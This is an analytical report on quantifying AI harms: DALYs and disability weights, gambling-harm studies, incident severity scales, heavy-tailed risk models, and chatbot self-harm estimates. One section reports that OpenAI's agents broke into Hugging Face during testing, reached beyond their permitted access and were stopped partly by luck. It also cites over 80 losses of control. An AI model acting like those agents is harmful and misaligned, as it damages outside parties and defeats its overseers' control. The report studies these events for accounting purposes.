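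Recent rounds of the study multiply the weight by prevalence instead, which gives the same result when the number of cases is stable. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) estimates a world total of 2.80 billion DALYs for 2023, of which 1.81 billion were years of life lost and 990 million were years lived with disability. Depression and anxiety are among the three largest causes of years lived with disability.

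In an invented example, suppose chatbots mildly harm one million people for a tenth of a year each, with a weight of 0.02, and cause 40 people to die 50 years early.

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2,000 DALYs

40 × 50 = 2,000 DALYs

The two burdens are equal. If the mild weight is actually 0.01, the mild harm comes to 1,000 DALYs and the deaths cause twice the burden. If it is 0.03, the mild harm is the larger burden. A regulator's priorities could therefore depend on a difference of 0.01 in a weight that nobody can observe directly.

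### Where the weights come from

The study's weights come mostly from the general public. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes the procedure. Researchers surveyed people in nine countries, from Bangladesh to the United States, and ran an open internet survey. They described each health state in at most 35 words of everyday language, showed participants descriptions of two people at a time, and asked which person was healthier.

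These answers rank the health states and also indicate how far apart they are. If 95% of participants pick the same person as healthier, the two states are probably far apart, and if 55% do, they are probably close. A statistical model turns the percentages into positions on a line. But the comparisons don't involve death, so they can't show where on the line a weight of 1 belongs. To place it, the researchers asked participants to compare the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent illness. If someone thinks preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, their answer implies a weight of 0.2 for that illness.

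How much mild harm counts as equal to a death therefore depends on this last set of questions, which people find hard to answer. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* instead used the global weights to fix the ends of its scale, and it notes that earlier web surveys had produced low-quality answers to such questions.

The weights below date from the study's 2013 round. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability* reports that the 2015 round used the same weights. Later rounds have largely kept them.

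| Health state | Disability weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder, mild | 0.030 | 0.018–0.046 |
| Anxiety disorder, moderate | 0.133 | 0.091–0.186 |
| Depression, mild | 0.145 | 0.099–0.209 |
| Depression, moderate | 0.396 | 0.267–0.531 |
| Anxiety disorder, severe | 0.523 | 0.362–0.677 |
| Depression, severe | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 |
| Schizophrenia, acute | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 |

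If the million people in the example had mild anxiety, they would lose 3,000 DALYs, with a range from 1,800 to 4,600. The 2,000 DALYs from the deaths fall inside that range, so even with an established weight, an analyst can't tell which harm is greater. If the analyst classified the same people as having mild depression, the estimate would be 14,500 DALYs, almost five times as high, and the two conditions can be hard to tell apart in a chat log.

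Weights also can't be added when one person has two conditions, because the sum could exceed 1. Researchers usually multiply the fractions of full health that each condition leaves. Someone with moderate depression and moderate anxiety keeps 0.604 × 0.867 = 0.524 of full health, so the combined weight is 0.476, compared with 0.529 if the weights were added.

The smallest weights are the least certain in relative terms. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries*, a survey of 37,318 people, mild anaemia had a weight of 0.004 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.009, a ninefold range. The relative range is much narrower for severe states. The researchers could compare their weights with the global ones for 226 states, and 55 differed by more than a factor of two. But the researchers who estimated the global weights had found no systematic variation with education or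 income.

The Global Burden of Disease study has no weight for dependence on a chatbot or for the distress of discovering that a trusted adviser made things up. An analyst has to use the weight of a similar state or commission new ratings.

### The gambling precedent

Researchers have already done this for gambling. Like chatbot use, gambling is a common activity that does a little harm to many people and severe harm to a few, and it had no existing weights for the milder cases. In *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria*, Browne, Langham and colleagues (2016) set out to estimate the total burden of gambling in the Australian state of Victoria.

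The study began with an online survey in which 4,136 people affected by gambling went through a checklist of 73 possible harms. They also completed the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question test. A score of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. Software turned each person's answers into a short description of their situation. Then 735 raters, including both professionals and members of the public, judged 798 of these descriptions. One of the two rating methods was the time trade-off, in which raters state how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid a condition. Giving up one year in ten implies a weight of 0.1.

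The average weights were 0.13 for low-risk gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.44 for problem gamblers. After multiplying by the number of people in each group, Browne and colleagues attributed 50% of the harm to low-risk gamblers, 34% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15% to problem gamblers. Their figures imply about 11 low-risk gamblers for every problem gambler, which is why the low-risk group accounted for more harm despite its lower weight. The total harm was about two thirds of the burden of major depression in Victoria. They concluded that policymakers should look beyond problem gambling to the milder problems of a much larger group.

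#### Is a smaller savings account a harm?

Delfabbro and King (2017) soon criticised the finding for low-risk gamblers in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*. They argue that the research misclassifies some low-risk gamblers, confuses behaviour with harm and sets the threshold for harm too low. They also object to yes-or-no questions. Someone who has missed the rent once gives the same answer as someone who misses it every month, so the answers don't show how often severe gamblers suffer each harm.

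Delfabbro develops the point about thresholds in *Understanding Gambling Harm*, an article for IAGR, an association of gambling regulators. Low-risk gamblers mostly reported effects such as having less money for other leisure activities. He regards this as an opportunity cost, which people incur whenever they choose one thing over another, and asks whether going to a sports match every weekend would also count as harmful. He likens weighing these mild harms against severe ones to comparing 50 sneezes with one case of flu.

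His most striking example is a later study in Tasmania. It attributed more harm to recreational gamblers, who had no sign of a gambling problem, than to moderate-risk and problem gamblers together. The recreational gamblers averaged 0.05 out of 10 on a harm scale. They would get that average if one in 20 of them ticked a single item, so careless answers alone could account for it. When researchers in New South Wales asked only about moderate and severe harms, they found that moderate-risk and problem gamblers bore the vast majority of those harms.

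This is a strong criticism of the items but a weaker one of the method. In principle, a disability weight makes a threshold unnecessary, because a trivial loss gets a trivial weight. But raters may not be able to produce weights that small. They may assume that anything described as a gambling problem must be bad, or compare the person described with someone in perfect health, even though few people are perfectly healthy.

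#### Asking gamblers about their own health

Some of the original team later tried a method that doesn't require people to imagine someone else's life. In *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) asked 2,603 Australian gamblers about their own pain, mood, energy and daily functioning, in questions that didn't mention gambling. They compared people with and without gambling problems, after weighting the groups to be similar and adjusting for drinking, drug use, smoking and mental disorders.

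The table compares the results with those of a report for New Zealand's health ministry, *Economic and Social Costing of Gambling in Aotearoa New Zealand 2023-24* (Browne, Tulloch and colleagues, 2025). That report took its weights from a review of both kinds of study.

| | Low-risk weight | Moderate-risk weight | Problem gambling weight | Low-risk share of gamblers' burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
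| Victoria, 2016: raters judged descriptions | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 50% |
| Victoria, 2022: gamblers' own health | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.099 | 15% |
| New Zealand, 2025: review of both methods | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 40% |

From the first row to the second, the weight for problem gambling fell by a factor of four and the weight for low-risk gambling by a factor of 26. The low-risk weight in the second row was also not statistically significant. Its standard error was 0.006, so the 95% interval runs from a small benefit to a loss of about 0.017. Across roughly 575,000 low-risk gamblers in Victoria, that interval runs from 4,000 DALYs gained to nearly 10,000 lost each year, compared with about 6,500 lost by problem gamblers. An error too small to matter for any individual therefore makes the ranking of the groups uncertain.

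The 2022 weights could be too low. The health questions cover physical pain, which gambling seldom causes, and miss much of what it does to finances and relationships. Adjusting for depression and anxiety also removes any harm that gambling causes by making people depressed or anxious. The participants came from a commercial survey panel, and people in a severe crisis may not have joined.

Each group's share of the harm also depends on how researchers define the groups. When the 2022 team sorted the same people with a ten-item harm questionnaire instead of the problem gambling index, the total burden stayed at about 20,000 DALYs, but the mildest group's share rose from 15% to 42%. A finding that "mild users" bear most of the harm from chatbots would likely be just as sensitive to the definition of "mild".

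In all three rows, people below the threshold for problem gambling account for at least two thirds of the burden on gamblers, so this part of the finding has held up better. The University of Bristol's *Gambling impacts people’s quality of life as severely as chronic medical conditions* (2026) describes a British study of more than 4,500 people that also found the largest share of harm among people with low and moderate severity.

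Counting harm to families raises problem gamblers' share of the burden. The New Zealand report assumes that each problem gambler affects six other people, each moderate-risk gambler three and each low-risk gambler one, and that the people around problem gamblers are more likely to suffer harm to their health. On those assumptions, others lose slightly more healthy years than the gamblers. When both losses are counted, problem gamblers account for about 45% of the burden and low-risk gamblers for 23%. An estimate for chatbots that covered only users could likewise understate the share of harm from severe cases, because a suicide or a psychotic episode probably affects relatives much more than mild dependence does.

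### Severity scales for AI incidents

Nobody has rated AI harms on the scale from full health to death in this way. Existing scales rank incidents by severity instead. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates every entry in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, psychological harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker's maintainers warn that one incident can count in several categories, that "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, and that the scale doesn't capture harm that builds up over many events.

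*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version in which one request to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet summarised the reports and identified the harms. A second request rated the severity of those harms from the structured summary alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. The maintainers now say the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other.

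These ratings form an ordinal scale, which ranks incidents by severity without showing how much worse one level is than another. An analyst can still use them to pick out the most severe incidents for closer study, find the median level, or check whether the share of incidents at level 4 or above has risen. If one product has fewer incidents than another at or above each level, its total harm is lower however much harm each level represents, provided that the ratings are right and each incident counts once.

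Adding the levels is a different matter, as an invented comparison shows.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 at level 2 | 3 at level 5 |
| Total if the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Total if they are worth 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 |

Both sets of values preserve the order of the levels, so the scale gives no reason to prefer either, but they lead to different conclusions about which product did more harm. Averages have the same problem. Adding across categories is even less justified, since Mylius writes that he and his collaborators "do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories", so a level 3 privacy infringement need not be as bad as a level 3 physical injury.

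#### AI Harmonics

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to avoid using distances between severity levels. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository, each recording a type of harm and the group it affected. But their severity order ranks the affected groups, not the types of harm. In their illustrative ranking, artists are lowest, followed by people such as investors and workers, with users sixth of nine and the general public highest. A type of harm scores high if its annotations are concentrated in the highly ranked groups. Political and economic harm scored 0.85, physical harm 0.73, and financial and business harm 0.51.

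Vei and colleagues present the score as free of assumptions about the distance between ranks. Their formula, however, can be rearranged as

score = (average rank − 0.5) / number of groups

Averaging ranks assumes that the gap between first and second is the same size as the gap between eighth and ninth, which is the kind of assumption the researchers wanted to avoid.

The ranking of harm types barely changed when the researchers swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, but that is a mild test. Across all possible orderings of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, and the order they chose puts it near the top of that range. They intend others to supply their own order, but even a better one would leave the scores unsuitable for estimating total harm. A user's death and a user's minor annoyance get the same rank, and because the method uses shares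 rather than counts, ten incidents can score as high as ten thousand.

### Objections to a single scale

DALYs avoid the problem of unknown distances, but they measure only loss of health. When OpenAI's agents leaked users' images, a user who never found out lost no health, yet most people would agree that the leak wronged them. If software rejects a job applicant because of her race and she becomes depressed, DALYs count the depression, but they would count it the same if the rejection had been fair. This objection seems right, and a better weight for privacy would not answer it, because being wronged isn't a state of health.

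CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University whose taxonomy underlies most of the MIT categories, separates tangible harm from intangible harm, such as violations of privacy or civil rights. Its framework left severity for future versions. Another approach is multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a panel scores each problem on several criteria and decides how much each criterion counts. The National Centre for Social Research used it to compare the harms of gambling with those of cocaine and alcohol. A panel could include injustice as a criterion, but the result would depend on how much weight its members gave it.

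A different objection accepts that mild harms are harms, but denies that enough of them can outweigh a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him from severe pain would interrupt the broadcast, and Scanlon thought we should rescue him however many people were watching. DALYs conflict with this view because they add up harms across people, so with a large enough audience, even a minute of mild frustration per viewer would total more than any one person's suffering.

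A cut-off would fix that case but create other problems. If harms with a weight below 0.03 counted for nothing, the million people in the opening example would be counted as losing nothing at a weight of 0.02 but 3,000 DALYs at 0.03. It would also be hard to defend ignoring a harm below the cut-off if it lasted for years. Apart from the philosophical question, the smallest weights call for caution because they are the hardest to measure and are multiplied by the largest numbers of people. It makes sense to show the burden separately for each range of weights, so that readers who distrust or reject the lowest range can leave it out.

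Many disability scholars reject the scale itself. A weight of 0.4 seems to imply that a year of a disabled person's life is worth 0.6 of anybody else's. These scholars also point out that most raters have never lived with the conditions they judge, and that people who have them often rate their own lives much higher. They add that much of what makes a disability bad is how society treats it. It was also unclear whether the global weights reflected the preferences of poor communities, so Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) collected weights in a poor part of Cape Town for *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*.

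The weights are usually defended as measures of lost health, not of a person's worth. This defence works for questions about which of two people is healthier, but it is less convincing for the questions that tie the scale to death, because deciding whether preventing illness does as much good as saving lives requires a value judgement. The method does avoid treating a suicide as less serious because the person was already depressed, which would be especially troubling in estimates of harm from chatbots. Everyone of the same age has the same reference life expectancy, so the death counts for as many lost years as any other suicide at that age. An analyst who reduced those years because of the depression would undo this equal treatment.

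### Money and separate totals

Monetary estimates can include some harms that DALYs leave out, such as losses from fraud or time off work. Browne and colleagues estimated the total social cost of gambling in New Zealand at NZ$4.2 billion for 2023–24. To include health, they valued a year of healthy life at the country's economic output per person, NZ$78,613, with a range from half to one and a half times that amount.

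The gamblers' own 38,709 lost years were worth about NZ$3 billion at the central value. But the weights already reflected money troubles, broken relationships and problems at work, which the researchers had costed separately. To avoid double counting, they kept only the 29.3% that an earlier analysis had attributed to emotional and psychological harm, and subtracted the distress from depression they had already counted. This left NZ$831 million, with a range of NZ$385 million to NZ$1.28 billion. This adjustment had a larger effect than the choice of value within that range. A chatbot estimate that added fraud losses to the DALYs of distressed fraud victims would need a similar adjustment.

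Putting a price on health doesn't resolve disputes about mild harms, because if every healthy year has the same price, the million mild cases still equal the 40 deaths. The price matters only when health losses are compared with or added to financial losses. The $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 would equal about 17,900 healthy years at $50,000 each, or about 6,000 at $150,000. Pricing a year at output per person also makes the same illness count for less in a poorer country, and a dollar total counts $1,000 taken from a pensioner's savings the same as $1,000 taken from a bank.

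The alternative is to publish separate totals and leave the weighing to readers.

| Type of harm | What to report |
|---|---|
| Death | Number of deaths and years of life lost |
| Illness and distress | Cases and years lived with disability, by range of weights |
| Financial loss | Amount lost and number of victims |
| Privacy violations and discrimination | People affected, by type of violation |

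Comparing two products requires no weights if one does less of every type of harm. Otherwise, a regulator has to judge how much each type matters. Choosing without stated weights can hide that judgement, while a total in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) makes it visible. For health harms, it seems best to publish a separate total for each type alongside DALY totals calculated under several plausible sets of weights. Privacy violations and discrimination should be left out of the DALY totals, with a note beside them saying so, so that readers don't mistake a health total for all the harm.

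## Rare and very severe events

Adding up observed cases works well when no single case matters much to the total. But if a few events cause much of the harm, several years of records may include none of them, and the total will be far too low. If the records include one, the same method makes an ordinary year look much worse than it is.

### Frequency and severity

Insurers deal with this by separating how often incidents happen from how bad each one is. They model the number of incidents in a period, often with the Poisson distribution, and then draw a severity for each incident from a second distribution. The total is the sum of those severities. On average,

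expected total = expected number of incidents × mean severity

An analyst can estimate the first factor from the many small incidents, but the second depends heavily on the few large ones.

For severities that vary enormously, a common choice is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident is more severe than x is

(minimum severity / x)^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly incidents become rarer as severity increases, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Suppose each incident causes the loss of at least one healthy year of life and α is 1.2. The mean severity is α / (α − 1) = 6 years, but the median is only 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.8 years. The largest 1% of incidents account for 0.01^((α − 1)/α), or about 46%, of all the harm.

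An analyst who averages the severities in a record of such incidents will usually get less than 6. The table gives the average in a typical record, meaning that half of all records of that length would give a lower one. (All rows but the first are approximations.)

| Incidents in the record | Average severity in a typical record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 |

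With a single incident, the average is below the true mean 88% of the time, and this share falls only to 83% in extremely long records. The remaining records overstate the mean, sometimes enormously. The errors cancel out across all possible records, but an analyst with only one record will probably underestimate the mean.

Longer records also tend to contain a more severe worst incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, warns that the upper limit of incident severity seems to be rising, from a chatbot's invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. Some of that rise would have happened even if no system had become more dangerous. If α is 1.2, a record with ten times as many incidents typically has a largest incident about seven times as severe.

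The basic model assumes that incidents are independent, which is doubtful for language models. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could hurt the customers of many firms at once. Suppose that a faulty update harms 10,000 people once every ten years, on average. The expected harm is the same as from 1,000 separate cases a year, but about nine years out of ten would have no cases. An analyst should model the update as one very severe incident rather than 10,000 independent ones.

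### What a clean record rules out

Suppose reviewers check a million randomly chosen conversations for some very severe outcome and find none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. Finding no events in n trials is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In this example, the rate could still be as high as three per million conversations, or 3,000 per billion.

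The 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the limit is too low if the reviewers miss cases, and it doubles to 6,000 if they detect only half. The rule also requires the sample to resemble the conversations it is meant to represent, so finding no severe events in a million conversations about programming would be weak evidence about conversations with people in crisis.

The rule also applies to time. Four years without a given kind of catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to 3/4, or 0.75 a year, if the rate is constant. This limit is very weak, and the assumption of a constant rate is doubtful when the models and their uses change every few months.

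Developers can learn more from a test that finds no failures by measuring how close each prompt came to producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a given prompt would elicit a harmful reply, even when most replies to it were harmless. They then used the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological requests, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider set of tests, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that relied on the average prompt.

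This method is useful for finding failures before a release, but it assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. It also forecasts only what a model will write, so estimating harm would still require the probability that somebody acts on it. Realistic examples of the rarest behaviours are also difficult to get. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating them and finds that no earlier training method beats a simple baseline, which samples replies until some show the behaviour and then trains a model on those.

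### Fitting a tail to a short record

An analyst could estimate α from past incidents and use it to calculate the mean severity. The standard error of the usual estimate is about α/√n, so with 100 incidents and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% interval runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. If α is 1.44, the mean is 3.3 times the minimum, but if α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite unless something limits how severe an incident can be. An analyst with 100 incidents would therefore know very little about the mean, even if the shape of the distribution were certain.

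Real data seldom follow one distribution across all sizes. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses extreme value theory, in which researchers choose a high threshold and fit a separate distribution to the losses above it. This keeps the many small losses from determining the shape of the tail but leaves fewer data to fit.

Wars are a well-known example of how far an observed average can fall below the true mean. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) examines 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The distribution has such a heavy tail that its mean at first looks infinite. The paper then caps casualties at the world population and estimates a true mean at least 1.5 times the observed average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the ratio at about three. It also reports no trend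 in the time between conflicts with more than 50,000 casualties, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence that large wars have become rarer.

Computer crime is a closer comparison for harm from language models. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) estimates α at about 0.7 for large identity thefts, which implies an infinite mean unless the size of a theft has an upper limit. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), statistical tests couldn't determine which of two distributions better fit the largest breaches. Distributions that agree on recorded breaches can still give very different probabilities for much larger ones.

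Data on smaller events can partly make up for a lack of data on large ones. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, began with 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years. Only six were from the last decade, too few to fit any distribution. They used a language model to find more than 150 smaller events with at least two victims each in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and ranked them by number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss. A power law was plausible for the whole set, and each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times rarer. They expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in those five years about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

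This is probably the best model to copy for AI incidents, but the 206-year figure is extrapolated from five years of claims. The extrapolation would fail if the largest events had different causes from the small ones, or if AI agents changed how often attacks succeed. The number of victims is also a rough guide to losses. The four known catastrophes in the data all ranked in the top ten by number of victims, but one ranked seventh, behind several events with smaller losses.

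Research on industrial failures has the same problem. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system* (2026) reports that the number of power outages in a single event has an approximate power-law tail, so ordinary averages vary too much to be useful. The paper uses logarithms instead, which give a steadier measure of resilience, but an average of logarithms can't be multiplied by the number of events to get a total.

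No published study appears to have fitted a distribution to the tail of harm from AI incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity levels can't be used for this because they only rank incidents. The nearest work is *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which concerns wrong answers. It gave 10,000 questions to each of 21 open models and had other language models rate the errors from 0 to 4, with confident fabrication at the top. Two models had the same error rate, 58.6%, but one had a much heavier tail of severe errors. No model's error severities followed a pure power law.

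Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 models and never too high. This is a reason for caution about using mild incidents to predict catastrophes, but the result can't be used to estimate α for harm, because a scale that ends at 4 can't represent extreme events and a fabricated answer may not hurt anyone.

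When analysts have no loss data, they can borrow a distribution from a similar technology. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with failures of conventional warehouse machines and adds a small probability of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution to represent AI. Experts choose both that probability and the heaviness of the tail. If the average loss is 1 for an ordinary failure and 1,000 for an extreme one, an extreme probability of 0.1% doubles the expected loss, while 0.01% raises it by a tenth. The estimate therefore depends on the experts' judgement, which a few years of data could do little to correct.

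### Realised harm, expected harm and near misses

Realised harm is the harm that occurred in a given period. Expected harm is the average harm that would occur over many such periods with the same systems, uses and safeguards. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused much less or none.

A burden estimate for a past year should contain only realised harm, meaning healthy years that people actually lost. Expected harm is the better guide for choosing safeguards or comparing two years, since luck affects it less. Near misses belong in a separate register, which analysts can use to estimate expected harm. If a year brings 100 near misses, each of which had a 1% chance of causing the loss of 1,000 healthy years, the expected harm is 1,000 years, although the realised harm may be zero. The two figures should not be added, because average realised harm approaches expected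 harm over a long period and the sum would count the same harm twice.

#### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents needs an entry in more than one of these accounts. It happened during an internal evaluation, when no customer was using the agents, so a strict count of harm from deployed models would leave it out. It seems better to include it and label it as harm from testing, because it harmed an outside company.

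Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the investigation later established that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

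| Item | What is known | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Access to five datasets | Realised harm (confidentiality) |
| Hugging Face's clean-up | About a third of its infrastructure rebuilt, credentials replaced | Realised harm (response cost, amount apparently not public) |
| OpenAI's investigation | 3 million hours of chip time, worth $4–15 million | Response cost, if it was extra spending |
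| Hugging Face's demand | $100 million of computing power | Neither, unless it reflects proven losses |
| Public models and software | No tampering found | Near-miss register |

The rebuilding figure comes from Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. Staff couldn't always tell harmless leftovers of the test from malicious code, so they rebuilt any system they doubted. The rebuilding was a real loss even if some of those systems were clean. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) gives about $7 million as the most likely value of OpenAI's investigation, but notes that the company may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. In that case, the loss is the research that the investigation delayed.

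*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not agreed to the demand by 27 July. A payment would move the loss from one company to the other without changing its size. The civil penalties California is seeking, $2,500 per violation for each defendant, would also move a loss without changing its size. The table is incomplete because OpenAI found that its agents had breached four other services, where the damage is unclear.

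On this evidence, the actual harm was modest. The intrusion caused no known loss of health, so it adds nothing to a DALY total, and its known financial cost is in the millions of dollars.

A near-miss entry would record what the agents could have damaged, what they left intact, and what stopped them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were responsible. Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents ceased to exist. The outside investigators couldn't determine why, but thought OpenAI had probably ended those evaluations without knowing what the agents were doing. The entry should distinguish this luck from Hugging Face's own detection and containment, which might work again. It should also record that OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the agents' logs.

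The chance that the attack could have gone much worse should be recorded in a separate field and labelled as a judgement. If tampering with public models would have cost $1 billion, a 0.1% chance gives an expected loss of $1 million and a 10% chance gives $100 million. The public record doesn't show which is closer. A register of many near misses would help more than a close study of one. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

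### Whether to count catastrophic risk

The case for including catastrophes is strongest when the tail is heavy. The fivefold to sevenfold drop that Henderson and colleagues found corresponds to an α between about 0.70 and 0.85. With an α of 0.8, capping severity at 1,000 times the minimum gives a mean of 16 times the minimum, and raising the cap to a million times gives a mean of 75 times. If AI harm has a similar tail, an estimate that excludes catastrophes omits most of the expected harm, and a regulator who relied on it would spend too little on preventing them. Trout and colleagues also warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover.

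The objection to including rare catastrophes in the total is that a guess could outweigh everything researchers have measured. Suppose people lose 10,000 healthy years annually to observed harms, and the feared catastrophe would kill 10 million people who each had 40 healthy years left. The catastrophe would add 400,000 years to the annual total if its probability were 1 in 1,000 a year, but only 4,000 if it were 1 in 100,000. Four years without such a catastrophe are too few to tell which probability is closer to the truth, so the total would depend mostly on whose estimate was used. At the higher probability, halving the observed harm would reduce the total by only about 1%.

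Both arguments seem right, but they concern different totals. Catastrophic risk belongs in an estimate of expected harm, which would be misleading without it, but not in an estimate of realised harm. Analysts should report it on a separate line of the expected-harm estimate, with a range of probabilities and the names of the people who chose them. Insurers face a similar division. Because ordinary policies can't absorb the losses from society-wide AI catastrophes, Trout and colleagues propose covering them separately, through arrangements such as catastrophe bonds and government guarantees.

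## Combining the evidence on chatbots and self-harm

The self-harm estimate by Mengesha and colleagues combines company statistics, test results, market data and incident databases. Rebuilding it step by step shows which of its results depend on good evidence and which depend on a guess.

### The question and the evidence

The researchers begin with a question in four parts, a format they call SORT:

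- Subject: conversations between US users and chatbots.
- Opportunity: the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- Risk event: the chatbot encourages the thoughts or the self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- Timeframe: one calendar year.

The format is adapted from one that doctors use to frame clinical questions (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome). A small change to any part can produce a very different answer. If the subject were teenagers and the risk event were death by suicide, a database search would return few full matches and many partial ones, such as those involving adults or people who survived.

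They then sort the available evidence into four tiers.

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source counts the events, as with compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | No single source is complete, but several together give an estimate |
| 3 | Asking experts for a range | Public data can't support even a rough estimate |
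| 4 | Abstaining | The experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure. For self-driving cars, the harm data is Tier 1, and the researchers estimate that harm rose about 85% from 2024 to 2025. The exposure data is only Tier 2. They estimate that miles driven doubled from 78 million to 156 million, which would mean that harm per mile fell by about 7.5%. But their plausible ranges for mileage allow growth of 69% to 128%, and at the low end harm per mile would have risen. The self-harm estimate has no Tier 1 data for either harm or exposure.

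### From weekly users to undesired responses

The calculation starts with the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which rises from 34 million to 243 million over the two years. The researchers multiply this by 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users whom OpenAI found to show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Summing over the weeks gives an exposure of about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiply by the share of undesired responses, which they put at 60% initially, then 20%, then 8% as the models improved.

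The table reconstructs the arithmetic under simple assumptions. Weekly users grow linearly from 34 million to 68 million during 2024, then to 243 million during 2025. The share of undesired responses changes on 15 August 2025, the date of the GPT-5 version that OpenAI used as its baseline, and again with the 3 October update.

| Period | Average weekly users | Exposure | Undesired share | Undesired responses |
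|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 million | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| 1 January to 14 August 2025 | 122 million | 5.9 million | 60% | 3.6 million |
| 15 August to 2 October 2025 | 189 million | 2.0 million | 20% | 0.4 million |
| 3 October to 31 December 2025 | 222 million | 4.2 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 156 million | 12.1 million | 35% | 4.3 million |

This is close to the researchers' own result for 2025, which is about 4 million undesired responses out of 12 million, or 33%. Undesired responses therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure grew by a factor of 3, so the rate in 2025 was 1.7 / 3, or roughly 0.56 times the rate in 2024. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3 / 1.7, although it gives the right answer.)

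The researchers calculate undesired responses by multiplying exposure by a share, so the number of users and the 0.15% almost cancel out of the rate and affect only how much weight each part of 2025 gets. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore follows from the three shares and the dates on which they changed, and is not an independent finding about what happened to users.

The annual totals also hide most of the change in undesired responses over time. Under the assumptions in the table, there were about 31,000 a week at the start of 2024, 159,000 a week in mid-August 2025 and 29,000 a week at the end of that year. Comparing the annual totals would show a rise of two thirds, even though the weekly number had fallen below its starting level by December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a single period.

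### The four trajectories

The researchers classify each harm by the direction of two trends.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: keep monitoring in case safeguards fail | Escalating: act urgently |
| Exposure falling | Receding: continue current measures | Concentrating: protect the smaller group still exposed |

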